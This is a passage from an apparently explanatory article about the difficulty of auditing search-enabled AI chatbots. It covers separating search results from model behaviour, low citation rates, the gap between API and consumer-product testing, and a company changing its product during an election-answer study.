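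To separate these, researchers would run one model's queries through another company's search tool, then give the same pages to several models. They would also need all the pages the search returned, since citations can omit most of them. In the Japanese study, Gemini 2.5 Flash had web search enabled but included a link in only 0.1% of its answers.

Outsiders can't rearrange a consumer chatbot in this way. An API gives them more control, and Schaul used one for the Washington Post test, but Princeton CITP points out that consumer products add system prompts, tools and memory that an API may lack. Companies can also change a product during an audit. CyberScoop describes a study of election answers in which Google's AI wrote summaries in the first round. By the second round, it provided only links for election queries in incognito mode, which left no summaries to compare.
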